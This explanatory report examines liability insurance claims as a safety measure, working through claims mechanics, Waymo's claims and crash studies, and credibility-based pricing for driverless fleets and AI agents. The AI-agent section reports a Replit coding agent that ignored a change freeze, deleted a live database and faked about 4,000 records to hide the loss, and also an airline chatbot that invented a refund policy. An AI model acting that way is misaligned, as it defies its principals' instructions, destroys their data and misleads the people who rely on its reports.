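# Liability claims data as a safety signal for AI agents

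## What is a liability claim, and what does an insurer learn from it?

A liability claim is a demand for compensation that an injured person or firm makes against whoever it holds responsible. Insurers call the claimant a "third party" because the first two parties are the policyholder and the insurer. If the responsible party has liability insurance, its insurer examines the demand, pays what the policyholder owes, and records what happened, when, and how much it cost. A policyholder's claim for its own losses, such as a dent in its own van, is a first-party claim and falls under different cover.

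Insurers keep records of liability claims to set prices. Each claim also records a harm that someone cared enough to pursue, so the number of claims relative to the amount of activity is a rough measure of how dangerous the activity is. *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023) used claims this way to compare Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers. Insurers are now trying to price cover for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as moving money with little human supervision, but it is not yet known whether claims could measure the harm they do. Motor insurance is the easiest example of how claims become a measurement.

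### One claim, from the accident to the database

In an invented example, a delivery firm insures its vans for 2026. On 3 March, one of its drivers reverses into a parked car and crushes a door. The car's owner writes to the firm, which forwards the letter to its insurer, and the insurer learns of the accident on 10 March. During the week in between, actuaries (the specialists who estimate insurers' costs) would call the claim "incurred but not reported", because the insurer already owes the money but does not yet know it.

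A claims adjuster first makes the checks listed in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques*, a textbook for trainee actuaries. These include whether the policy was in force on the day, whether it covers this kind of damage, whether an exclusion or a deductible (a part of the loss that the policyholder bears) applies, how far the policyholder was at fault, and whether anyone else was. The car was standing still, so the adjuster puts the fault on the van driver. The adjuster then sets a case reserve, an estimate of what the insurer still has to pay on this claim, and revises it as the facts come in.

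| Date | What happens | Paid so far | Reserve | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | The insurer hears of the claim and the adjuster sets a reserve | $0 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 24 March | The garage finds a bent door pillar and the adjuster raises the reserve | $0 | $5,200 | $5,200 |
| 14 April | The insurer pays for the repair | $4,400 | $800 | $5,200 |
| 28 April | The insurer pays for the owner's hire car and closes the claim | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |

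The reported loss is the sum of the payments and the reserve. Each row of the table becomes a record in the insurer's claims database. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016) lists the usual fields: identifiers for the policy, the claim and the claimant; the dates of the loss, the report and the transaction; whether the claim is open or closed; the payment and the reserve; and any characteristics of the claim that the company chooses to collect, such as the type of injury. A separate policy database holds the premium and the facts about the van. By matching the two, the insurer can see which kinds of policyholder have accidents. It learns much less about why the driver failed to see the car, unless the company had already created a field for that.

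People report property damage quickly and insurers pay for it quickly, but injury claims take longer. The Society's textbook describes a motor accident from November 2008. The insurer learned of it about three months later and reserved $15,000 for the claim. It closed the claim in March 2010 after paying $26,000, reopened it ten months later, and closed it for good in March 2012 at a total cost of $49,000, including $11,500 for defence lawyers and an outside adjuster. The first estimate was reasonable given the facts available at the time, but the final cost was more than three times as high.

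Reserves also depend on how each insurer sets them. In the textbook's example, a medical malpractice policy pays up to $1 million, and the lawyers see an 80% chance of paying nothing on a claim and a 20% chance of paying the full limit. Some insurers would reserve the most likely outcome, $0. Others would reserve the average, $200,000, and others the full $1 million. Insurers can therefore hold very different reserves for the same claim until it settles.

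### From a pile of claims to a price per mile

A single claim shows that an accident happened. To judge whether the firm's vans are dangerous, the insurer also needs to know how much they were driven. This is their exposure, the amount of activity that could have produced a loss. Insurers choose a unit of exposure to suit the business. Home insurers use one house insured for one year, American insurers of workplace injuries use each hundred dollars of payroll, and an insurer of vans can use miles driven.

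Two ratios follow. Frequency is the number of claims divided by the exposure. Severity is the total cost of the claims divided by their number, or in other words the average cost of a claim. Multiply them and the number of claims cancels out, which leaves the average loss per unit of exposure. Insurers call this the pure premium:

pure premium = (claims ÷ exposure) × (losses ÷ claims) = losses ÷ exposure

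Suppose vans of this kind produce 3 claims per million miles, at an average of $5,000 each. The pure premium is then 3 × $5,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1.5 cents a mile. Three claims per million miles is realistic for property damage, since the human drivers in Di Lillo and colleagues' baseline had 3.26.

A van that covers 20,000 miles a year should therefore cost its insurer $300 a year in claims. The premium has to be higher, since it must also pay for handling claims, selling and running policies, and a profit. If the insurer charges $400, its loss ratio, meaning claims paid and reserved divided by premiums earned, comes to 75%. (Insurers "earn" a premium as time passes, so half of a one-year premium counts after six months.)

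Of these figures, insurers watch the loss ratio most closely, but it is the worst guide to safety because it depends on the price. If a competitor forces the insurer to cut the premium to $300, the loss ratio rises to 100% even though nobody is driving differently. The pure premium is a better guide, but it combines frequency and severity into one number. Vans with 3 claims per million miles at $5,000 each and vans with 0.3 claims at $50,000 each both cost 1.5 cents a mile, though a pedestrian might well prefer the vans with more frequent but smaller claims. Understanding harm therefore requires looking at frequency and severity separately.

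A fleet of 20 such vans drives 400,000 miles a year and should expect 1.2 claims. If accidents happen independently of one another, about three in ten fleets of this size will have no claims in a given year by luck, so a year without claims is weak evidence that a firm's drivers are careful.

Setting rates from past claims also assumes that the insured risks will not change much. A rate, as Werner and Modlin stress, is an estimate of future costs, and past losses matter only so far as they help predict those costs. Actuaries correct past losses for inflation, changes in the law and changes in the mix of policyholders. They can make these corrections with some confidence because next year's vans will be much like this year's.

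### Three ways insurers use the record

Underwriting is deciding whom to insure, on what terms and at what price. Much of it follows written guidelines, which may, for instance, require an underwriter to refuse a household with two or more losses in the past twelve months or refer it to a senior colleague. Underwriters also use their judgment about what the loss record does not yet show. If the delivery firm has just begun a serious safety programme, its past claims overstate its future ones, and the underwriter may take a percentage off the premium. Once the programme has had time to reduce claims, the underwriter should withdraw the discount, or the firm will get credit for the programme twice.

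Experience rating bases a policyholder's premium partly on its own past claims, usually those from the last two to five years. A shorter period responds faster to change but is more affected by chance. The insurer compares the firm's actual losses with those expected for a firm of that type, then adjusts the premium for only part of the difference. In Werner and Modlin's example for general business liability, losses were 24% above expectation and the premium rose by 10.7%, because the firm's own record had a weight of 0.44. Actuaries call this weight credibility, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies the idea to driverless cars. Many plans also cap how much of any one loss counts, so that a single unusual accident does not dominate a firm's record.

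Reinsurers insure insurers. In a quota share contract, the reinsurer pays a fixed proportion of every claim, so with a 30% share it would pay $1,500 towards the parked car. In an excess-of-loss contract, it pays only the part of a claim above an agreed amount, called the insurer's retention. With a retention of $100,000, a claim for $250,000 would cost the reinsurer $150,000, and the parked car would cost it nothing. A reinsurer therefore learns about rare, large claims from excess-of-loss contracts, but little about small ones. However, a reinsurer that deals with many insurers can get a broader picture than any one of them. Di Lillo and colleagues compared Waymo's claims with data on human drivers from Swiss Re, a reinsurer.

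### When the driver is an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as sending messages, changing files or moving money, with little human supervision. Most agents are built on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from large quantities of existing text. Three kinds of firm may be liable for an agent's mistakes, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that all three need insurance. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent, such as a shop that lets it deal with customers and issue refunds. The agent developer builds the agent and sells it to the deployer. The model provider supplies the underlying language model, on which many developers build. A single company can fill more than one of these roles.

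The best-known case so far was against a deployer, Air Canada. Its chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that did not exist, and the airline lost the case and had to honour the invented discount. The chatbot only answered questions, so it was barely an agent, but its mistake led to an ordinary liability claim, in which a customer suffered a loss and the firm that dealt with the customer paid for it.

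Trout and colleagues also describe a coding agent from the software company Replit that was told to freeze all changes but deleted a live database, then faked about 4,000 records to cover the gap. The database's owner bears that kind of loss first, and it becomes a liability claim only if the owner demands compensation from the developer. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, make the same distinction between the losses a firm suffers from its own use of AI and the harm it does to others. In their survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries, liability to third parties ranked second among concerns about generative AI, behind cybersecurity.

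An insurer that has paid for a loss gains the right to recover the money from another party whose fault contributed to it. This is called subrogation. If faulty brakes had sent the van into the parked car, the delivery firm's insurer could have pursued the brake maker. The shop's insurer might likewise pursue an agent developer or a model provider, as far as the contracts between them allow. The same mistake could therefore be recorded under the deployer's, the developer's or the model provider's policy, so counting only deployers' claims would miss some of the harm.

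### What an ongoing safety signal has to do

An ongoing safety signal is a measurement that people can repeat while a system is in use, so that they notice when it becomes more dangerous and can respond. Even a thorough test before release does not provide this. Liability claims would have to meet four requirements to serve as such a signal.

The signal must rise when harm rises, and preferably not for other reasons. Claims can fail both tests. If car owners stop claiming for small dents, the number of claims can fall without any fall in the number of dents. If garages raise their prices, severity rises even though the vans' collisions are no worse than before.

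A safety signal must also arrive while there is still time to act. The insurer heard about the parked car after a week and closed the file after eight, which is fast enough to retrain a driver. Claims for catastrophic injuries can take years to settle. There is even less time to act with AI agents, because Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks agents can finish alone doubles roughly every four months. They argue that lessons from claims will have to reach underwriters much faster than the traditional yearly cycle allows.

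Comparing systems requires a common unit of exposure, a common definition of a claim, and similar conditions. A van in a city centre has more to hit than one on a motorway, which is why Di Lillo and colleagues adjusted their human baseline for mileage and for the postcodes where the cars drove. Even within one company, the same term can refer to different sums. Werner and Modlin warn repeatedly that analysts must record which claims and exposures went into a ratio, because practice varies. The mile is an obvious unit of exposure for vans, but for agents someone would have to choose between tasks, hours, users and dollars moved, and the choice could change which agent looks safer.

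Finally, the signal must be hard to game, since the people it measures will care about the result. A delivery firm that knows its premium depends on its record can pay the car's owner $5,000 itself and keep the accident out of the database. Insurers can also influence the data temporarily, because until the malpractice claim settles, they can record it at $0, $200,000 or $1 million without lying.

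## What do insurance claims show about the safety of driverless cars?

Driverless taxis are the first automated systems that researchers have compared with human drivers on liability claims per mile. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. It has worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re since 2022, and the two companies published studies of Waymo's claims in 2023 and 2024. In both, Waymo's cars had far fewer claims per mile than human drivers. The evidence is strong for property damage and weaker for injuries, and the studies covered too few miles to support conclusions about deaths.

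### How Swiss Re and Waymo compared cars with people

The 2023 study, by Di Lillo and colleagues, covers just over 3.8 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in San Francisco and Phoenix with nobody behind the wheel. The researchers counted a claim if it had ended, or would probably end, in a payment, because a payment suggests that the car was at least partly responsible. They counted property damage and bodily injury claims separately because American motor insurance covers them separately, so one collision can appear in both counts.

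For the human baseline, the researchers used Swiss Re's records of private cars from 2016 to 2021, which cover more than 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles. The records do not show where each crash happened, so they selected claims by drivers who lived in the postcodes where Waymo operated, reasoning that most people crash close to home.

The records also show how long each car was insured, but not how far it was driven. To convert years into miles, the researchers estimated the average car's annual mileage by dividing official traffic totals by the number of registered vehicles. Suppose 1,000 cars produce 40 claims in a year. If each car covers 12,000 miles, the rate is 3.3 claims per million miles, but if each covers 10,000, the rate is 4. The researchers chose statewide traffic figures over city ones, which implied more miles per car and so a lower human claim rate for Waymo to beat.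 They then calculated a rate for each city and averaged the two, weighted by Waymo's mileage in each.

Waymo's driverless cars had three property damage claims, a rate of 0.78 per million miles. That was 76% lower than the human drivers' rate of 3.26. The cars had no bodily injury claims, while the human drivers had 1.11 per million miles.

Waymo's trained staff also drove the same fleet by hand for 14.4 million miles, which provides a control. Their property damage claims were 34% below the human baseline, at 2.22 against 3.34 per million miles. Part of the gap between Waymo and the average motorist may therefore come from running a professional fleet under strict rules rather than from the software. Over another 35.2 million miles, the software drove while a trained person sat ready to take over. The rate was then 0.17 property damage claims per million miles, less than a quarter of the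 rate for cars driving alone. But there were only six claims with a person ready to take over and three without, and the statistical ranges around the two rates overlap.

The 2024 study expanded to 25.3 million driverless miles and added Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024), a summary on the company's website, lists nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims. Human drivers would have had 78 and 26 over the same distance, so the driverless cars had 88% and 92% fewer. The human baseline also grew, to 200 billion miles.

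An average of all human drivers includes many people in old cars, so it is easy for a new vehicle to beat. Swiss Re and Waymo therefore added a stricter benchmark of human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021 with aids such as automatic emergency braking and blind spot warnings. Those cars would have had roughly 64 property damage claims and 20 injury claims over the same miles. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

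### Why use claims and not police reports?

Road safety researchers usually count crashes that the police have recorded, but many crashes go unreported. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites an estimate that American drivers failed to report more than half of their crashes to the police in 2019, including about a third of those with injuries. Di Lillo and colleagues preferred insurance claims because people report safety-relevant crashes to insurers more often and by more consistent standards. A claims adjuster also decides who was responsible, whereas a count of police reports gives one crash each to a van that reverses into a parked car and to the car it hits.

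For driverless cars, the bias is in the opposite direction. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. Until June 2025, they had to report almost any physical contact. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* counts 648 Waymo crashes in these federal reports over about 116 million miles, or 5.6 per million. That is about thirteen times the claim rate in the 2024 study. Comparing the federal reports with police records would make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

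Insurance claims also start with the person who suffered the loss, whereas the company that operates the car writes the federal crash report. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify, from the companies' descriptions, whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. The structured part of the report named a police agency in 512 crashes, but in 237 of these the written description didn't mention the police and the model classified the crash as too minor to report. Towing records are also misleading. Tow trucks took away only the driverless car in 791 crashes and only the other vehicle in 159, although the driverless car was often the one standing still. Jang attributes this to operators collecting any car that cannot resume driving itself, however light the damage.

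Swiss Re's claims records show what an injury cost but not how serious it was, and few researchers can get access to such records.

### What can two claims prove, or none?

Luck is a poor explanation for Waymo's zero injury claims over 3.8 million miles. At the rate for human drivers, that distance would bring about 4.2 claims. If claims arise independently of one another, the chance of seeing none would be e<sup>−4.2</sup>, or about 1.5%.

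The size of the improvement is much less certain. Di Lillo and colleagues' 95% interval reached up to 0.95 injury claims per million miles, only 14% below the human rate. Their data were therefore consistent with anything from a car that never injures anyone to one slightly safer than a human driver. Injury claims are also slow to arrive, and the study counted only those known by 1 August 2023. The researchers thought late claims were less likely for Waymo because it notices its collisions quickly, but an injured person can still wait before claiming.

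The 2024 study had more data, with two injury claims over 25.3 million miles. The 95% confidence interval for a count of two runs from about 0.24 to 7.2. The upper end is 7.2 because cars that averaged 7.2 claims over that distance would have two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Human drivers would have had 26, so the true reduction probably lies between 72% and 99%. The same calculation for the nine property damage claims gives a reduction of 78% to 95%.

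| Study | Type of claim | Waymo's claims | Human claims over the same miles | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 3.8 million miles | Property damage | 3 | 13 | 76% | 30% to 95% |
| 2023, 3.8 million miles | Bodily injury | 0 | 4 | 100% | 14% to 100% |
| 2024, 25.3 million miles | Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78% to 95% |
| 2024, 25.3 million miles | Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72% to 99% |

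These intervals account only for chance, not for errors in the human baseline. Waymo's two injury claims were also still open when the company published the study, so one or both might have closed without a payment.

### What has changed since 2024?

Swiss Re's study seems to be the newest claims study of a driverless fleet, and Jang's November 2026 literature survey still cites it for claims. Waymo has since announced that the insurer Allianz Partners will help it build an "insurance, claims, and safety research foundation" in Europe, starting with London and Munich, so European claims data may follow. For now, the newest evidence comes from crash reports.

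The most independent evidence came in July 2026 from Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American motor insurers. They read the federal reports on 736 crashes of automated vehicles on public roads between July 2021 and December 2024. Ignoring the cars' expensive sensors and the company name on the doors, they judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of the crashes to the police. In 64 of these, a Waymo car was driving with no human driver. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

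The result varied widely by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two such crashes there.

About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes (31 of 64) were empty. An empty car has no passengers to hurt, which lowers the injury rate without any improvement in driving. Jang attributes about 42% of the difference in injury share between driverless and human crashes to empty cars. Injury claims have the same bias, because liability insurance covers injuries to the responsible car's passengers as well as to people outside it.

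Teoh and colleagues found a smaller reduction than the claims studies did. Much of the difference arises because claims leave out most crashes in which the car was not at fault, and even a careful driver has many of those. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo car to be the main contributor in only five of the 64 crashes, and possibly in another five.

In September 2026, Waymo reported more than 270 million driverless miles through June in five metropolitan areas, more than ten times the distance covered by the 2024 claims study. It reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, regardless of who was at fault, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse.

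### How many miles would it take to say something about deaths?

People rarely die in car crashes relative to the miles they drive. The American rate is about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet can go a long way without a death and prove very little. A short calculation shows how far is enough. Suppose a fleet drives n miles with no deaths. The highest plausible death rate, r, is the one that would still produce no deaths 5% of the time:

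e<sup>−rn</sup> = 0.05, so rn ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

If a fleet drives n miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on its death rate is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Human drivers have about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need 3 ÷ (1.26 ÷ 100 million), or about 240 million miles without a death, to push its upper limit below the human rate. The 2024 claims study covered 25.3 million miles, about a tenth of that.

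Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the fatal crash rate at 6 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the national human rate. Their data on human drivers in the same cities, excluding freeways, give a closer comparison of about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles. At that rate, the expected number in 50 million miles would be 1.1, and there would be none about a third of the time by chance.

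By June 2026 Waymo had passed 240 million miles, but the mileage alone does not show how safe its cars are. The company's announcement groups deaths with serious injuries, and a single death would raise the distance needed to about 375 million miles. The calculation also assumes a constant death rate, although Waymo was changing its software and entering new cities during that time.

Less severe harms are easier to track. Waymo's safety page lists about 221 million driverless miles through March 2026, and the fleet covered roughly 50 million of them in the first three months of that year. At the 2024 claim rates, a quarter with that mileage would bring about 18 property damage claims and four injury claims. If a software update doubled the risk, property damage claims would rise to about 36, a number that a fleet with unchanged risk would almost never reach by chance. Injury claims would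 rise to eight, which a fleet with unchanged risk would reach or exceed in about one quarter out of twenty. A large driverless fleet can therefore use property damage claims as a regular check on its driving, provided that the people who hit or were hit by its cars claim promptly. Detecting the same change from injury claims would take several quarters.

### Objections to the claims studies

Waymo helped to write the studies of its own safety. The 2023 paper had six authors, three from Waymo and three from its business partner, Swiss Re. Waymo did not publish the underlying claims, so outsiders cannot check the counts. However, the human baseline came from Swiss Re, and several choices in the study made it harder for Waymo to compare well. The best answer to concerns about bias is that researchers with no tie to Waymo have reached similar conclusions from other data. Teoh and colleagues are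 one example, although they also had to rely on the mileage that Waymo publishes. No federal rule requires operators to report mileage, and other companies publish little or none, so neither study could include them.

Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, object that Di Lillo and colleagues estimated how many miles people drove. The criticism is fair for the 2023 injury result. If people drove about a sixth more than estimated, the human claim rate would fall to the top of Waymo's interval and the difference would no longer be statistically significant. The 2024 result is much harder to overturn. People would have had to drive more than three times the estimated mileage for the expected 26 injury claims to fall to 7.2, the upper end of the interval around Waymo's two. For property damage, they would have had to drive more than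 four times the estimate.

Chen and Shladover also criticize the 2023 study for pooling San Francisco and Phoenix, where driving conditions are very different. The IIHS results by city support this criticism. An average across cities can hide how modest the improvement is in the city that is hardest to drive in, and it changes when the fleet shifts miles from one city to another.

The most serious objection is that liability claims count only crashes for which the car's side has to pay. If a robotaxi brakes so abruptly that other drivers keep running into it, those drivers' insurers will usually pay, and the crashes won't count against the robotaxi. This matters because, according to Waymo (2020), nearly all the collisions and other contacts in its early public driving involved an error by a human driver or another road user, including all eight of the most severe.

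Crash reports can test this, because they include collisions regardless of fault. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used them to study 56.7 million of Waymo's driverless miles. Jang notes that the largest reduction in that study was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars, but the interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. So there is no sign that Waymo's driving causes extra crashes of this kind, though the evidence that it prevents them is weaker. Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human-driven cars did.

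Waymo's clean liability record therefore reflects better driving, but it took crash reports to show that. An insurer that saw only the liability claims could not tell a car that avoids collisions from one that gets into collisions the other party pays for.

### Three alarms that came from elsewhere

In 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. American drivers must normally stop for a bus that is letting children on or off, because a child may run into the road. *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) reports that the cars' failure to yield to buses in Austin drew the attention of local officials and federal safety regulators.

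Claims could not have revealed this problem until a car hit a child. When a car fails to stop for a bus but hits nobody, the near miss leaves no injury to claim for. Teoh and colleagues mention a separate crash, which federal investigators are examining, in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. That child's family could make a claim. Anyone relying on claims would have to wait for a crash like that one, whereas people near a bus can report the first car that fails to stop.

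Claims data would have been harder to use as a safety signal for Cruise, a driverless taxi company that General Motors owned. In October 2023, a vehicle with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged them along the road and probably injured them further. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month because of the crash, and a liability claim would have come later. Responsibility would probably have been split with the other driver, so the claim alone might have understated Cruise's part.

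It is less clear whether claims could have given an earlier warning. Crash reports already contained one. Chen and Shladover compared driverless cars' crashes in San Francisco up to August 2023 with those of Uber drivers in the city. They found a higher crash rate for Cruise's cars and a lower one for Waymo's, but cautioned that the samples were too small for conclusions. Cruise had published its own comparison, claiming 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over its first million miles. Chen and Shladover thought Cruise's method probably overstated how often the human drivers crashed.

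Cruise's insurer would have had records of some of the same crashes. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, 38 of them in 2023. They judged the Cruise car to be the main contributor, or possibly so, in nine. Those crashes would have produced at most nine claims within a single year, which might have led an underwriter to ask questions. The underwriter could not have learned from them how the car behaved with a person underneath it, because the record contains no earlier crash of that kind.

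California's action against Waymo in November 2026 is the clearest example of a danger that claims cannot show. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from all freeways, calling its driverless operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited several incidents, according to Carlson and Lung, including one in which three Waymo cars drove into roadworks on a closed section of Highway 101 south of San Francisco. Waymo said that the incidents involved no collisions or injuries, and it restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it reviewed its performance.

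Federal regulators had seen a related problem months earlier. In June, Waymo recalled thousands of cars for a software fix to keep them out of construction zones, after NHTSA cited 13 cases of cars entering them in Phoenix and San Francisco during April and May. A regulator who counts these cases can see a clear pattern, but they produce no insurance claims if nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged.

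The earlier claims studies could not show how safe the cars would be on freeways. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways between 2021 and 2024, and the service covered by the 2023 study largely avoided them. The 88% and 92% reductions in claims came from city streets, so they were not evidence of how the cars would behave around road crews at freeway speed.

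## How do insurers price driverless cars from a short loss record?

An insurer pricing next year's coverage for a driverless fleet may have too few claims from that fleet to estimate its claim rate reliably. Waymo had nine property damage claims over 25.3 million miles, or about 0.36 per million miles, compared with roughly 3 for human drivers. An insurer that bases its price on 0.36 loses money if the fleet was lucky, but one that uses 3 will lose the customer to a competitor who trusts the record. Actuaries have handled this kind of problem for more than a century by blending a customer's own claim rate with that of a wider group, giving the customer's record more weight the more credible it is.

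### Two ways to weigh nine claims

The blend is a weighted average, with a weight Z between 0 and 1:

estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × benchmark

The older way to choose Z starts from the number of claims that would make a record reliable enough to stand alone. Actuaries usually want the count to fall within 5% of its expected value 90% of the time. If claims arise independently, a count that averages n has a standard deviation of √n, and 90% of outcomes lie within about 1.645 standard deviations of the average. The standard therefore requires:

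1.645 × √n = 0.05 × n, so n = (1.645 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,082

A record with 1,082 claims gets a weight of 1. For a shorter record, actuaries reduce Z until chance can move the estimate no further than it could with 1,082 claims, which gives:

Z = √(claims ÷ 1,082), capped at 1

Waymo's nine claims give Z = √(9 ÷ 1,082), or about 0.09. The estimated claim rate is then 0.09 × 0.36 + 0.91 × 3, or about 2.76 claims per million miles, only 8% below the human rate of 3. Waymo's two injury claims would give a Z of about 0.04.

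The estimate of 2.76 is hard to defend as a forecast. At that rate the fleet should have had about 70 claims, and the chance of nine or fewer is below one in a billion billion. The rule also penalises safe fleets, because Z depends on the number of claims. A fleet with no claims would pay the human price however far it drove. Some actuaries avoid this by basing Z on the number of claims the benchmark predicts, here about 76, but that only lowers the estimate to 2.30. The classical rule limits how much chance can move a premium, but it doesn't account for how wrong the benchmark might be for this fleet.

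The Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann published a method in 1967 that does take account of it:

Z = n ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the exposure in millions of miles, and k is the variance in one fleet's results due to chance over a million miles, divided by the variance in true claim rates between fleets. If fleets are much alike, k is large, and an unusual record is probably due to chance. The more fleets differ, the smaller k is and the more trust a fleet's own record deserves. When n equals k, Z is one half, so k is also the distance at which the fleet's own record counts as much as the benchmark.

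To use the formula, the insurer has to say how much it thinks fleets differ. Suppose it starts with a weak prior, meaning a wide range of claim rates that it considers plausible before looking at the record. A common choice is a gamma distribution, which has an average and a "shape" number that controls how wide it is. With an average of 3 and a shape of 2, 95% of the range lies between about 0.4 and 8.4 claims per million miles. Mathematically, this is the same as having already seen two claims in two-thirds of a million miles. The insurer adds the real record:

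(2 + 9) ÷ (0.67 + 25.3) ≈ 0.42 claims per million miles

Bühlmann's formula gives the same answer. The chance variance is 3 per million miles, because the variance of a random count equals its average. The variance between fleets is 3² ÷ 2, or 4.5. So k is 3 ÷ 4.5, or 0.67, and Z is 25.3 ÷ (25.3 + 0.67), or 0.97.

Both methods use the same nine claims, miles and benchmark, yet the classical estimate is six and a half times the other.

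### The prior decides the price

The gap comes from the insurer's assumption about how much fleets differ. The table repeats the Bühlmann calculation with narrower priors. The last column prices 50 million miles, about what Waymo's fleet covered in the first quarter of 2026, at $5,000 a claim.

| Typical gap between a fleet's true rate and the average | k, million miles | Z | Claims per million miles | Expected claims cost |
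|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% (the weak prior) | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.42 | $106,000 |
| 20% | 8.3 | 0.75 | 1.01 | $253,000 |
| 10% | 33 | 0.43 | 1.86 | $465,000 |
| 3.6% | 252 | 0.09 | 2.76 | $690,000 |

The last row reproduces the classical answer. An insurer that applies the 1,082 rule to Waymo in effect assumes that fleets rarely differ from the average by more than a few per cent. That is implausible even for human drivers, since Waymo's own staff, driving the same cars by hand, had 34% fewer property damage claims than the baseline. The 10% row is hard to defend too, because its assumption would make nine claims in 25.3 million miles close to impossible. An actuary who saw that record should widen the prior.

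For a fleet with Waymo's mileage, then, a reasonable actuary should estimate well below 1 claim per million miles. A newcomer is much harder to price. If a new operator drives one million miles without a claim, the weak prior gives an estimate of 1.2 claims per million miles, and the 10% prior gives 2.9. Starting from Waymo's rate, with the same shape of 2, gives 0.3. The newcomer's clean record barely affects the choice between these estimates, since even a fleet as risky as human drivers would drive a million miles without a claim about one time in twenty.

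Actuaries normally measure k from the records of many similar policyholders. Only one driverless car operator has a long public record, so nobody can yet measure how much operators differ. Cruise's cars crashed more often than Waymo's in the same city, which is a reason not to charge newcomers Waymo's price.

### What are old miles worth in a new city?

Bühlmann's formula also assumes that the fleet's true claim rate stays the same over time, but driverless fleets keep entering new cities and changing their software. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, from June 2026, tries to price them despite these changes. The "operational design domain" is the set of roads, places and weather in which a system is meant to drive.

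The paper's model treats the number of crashes in each city, software version and quarter as a random count around an expected rate. The expected rate is a base rate multiplied by adjustments for road layout, weather and night driving, and by separate factors for the city, the software version and the combination of the two. Each factor stays close to 1 unless the data support a different value, which is a form of credibility weighting.

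To price a new city, the model relies most on the existing cities that resemble it. It measures resemblance with a small neural network trained on data about roads, population, land use and fatal crashes in 5,239 map hexagons, each about 460 metres across, from seven cities. The network learned to group hexagons where human drivers crash at similar rates. On the resulting scale, where 1 means identical, Boston and San Francisco score 0.87, and Denver and Austin score 0.76.

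For crashes, the paper uses Waymo's 648 federal reports from June 2025 to April 2026. Before running the full model, it calculates ordinary Bühlmann weights for the four cities:

| City | Crashes | Million miles | Own crash rate per million miles | Z | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 0.39 | 6.1 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 4.4 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 0.32 | 6.1 |
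| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 0.12 | 6.1 |

San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin get the same blended rate, although Austin's own rate is nearly 50% higher than San Francisco's. The weights imply a k of about 56 million miles, more than any of the four cities had. If each city's crash rate varied over time only by chance, the same totals would give a k below 1 million miles and every weight would exceed 0.9. The actual k is much larger because each city's crash rate varied between quarters and software versions far more than chance predicts. Some of that variation probably reflects real changes in the cars and their routes, and some may come from errors in the mileage, which the paper interpolates from Waymo's published totals and divides between cities in fixed shares. Whatever the cause, the variation means the insurer has to give the record less weight.

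The paper tests its model by hiding one city at a time and predicting its crash rate from the other three. Using a single average rate for every city predicts very badly, mostly because Phoenix's rate is about half the average. Letting rates differ by city removes most of the error. Adding the neural network's measure of similarity between cities brings no detectable improvement, and the predictions are slightly worse than those of a model that treats cities as unrelated. Simulations in the paper suggest that such a test would need about twelve cities to show the network's advantage over a simpler measure four times out of five, assuming the advantage exists.

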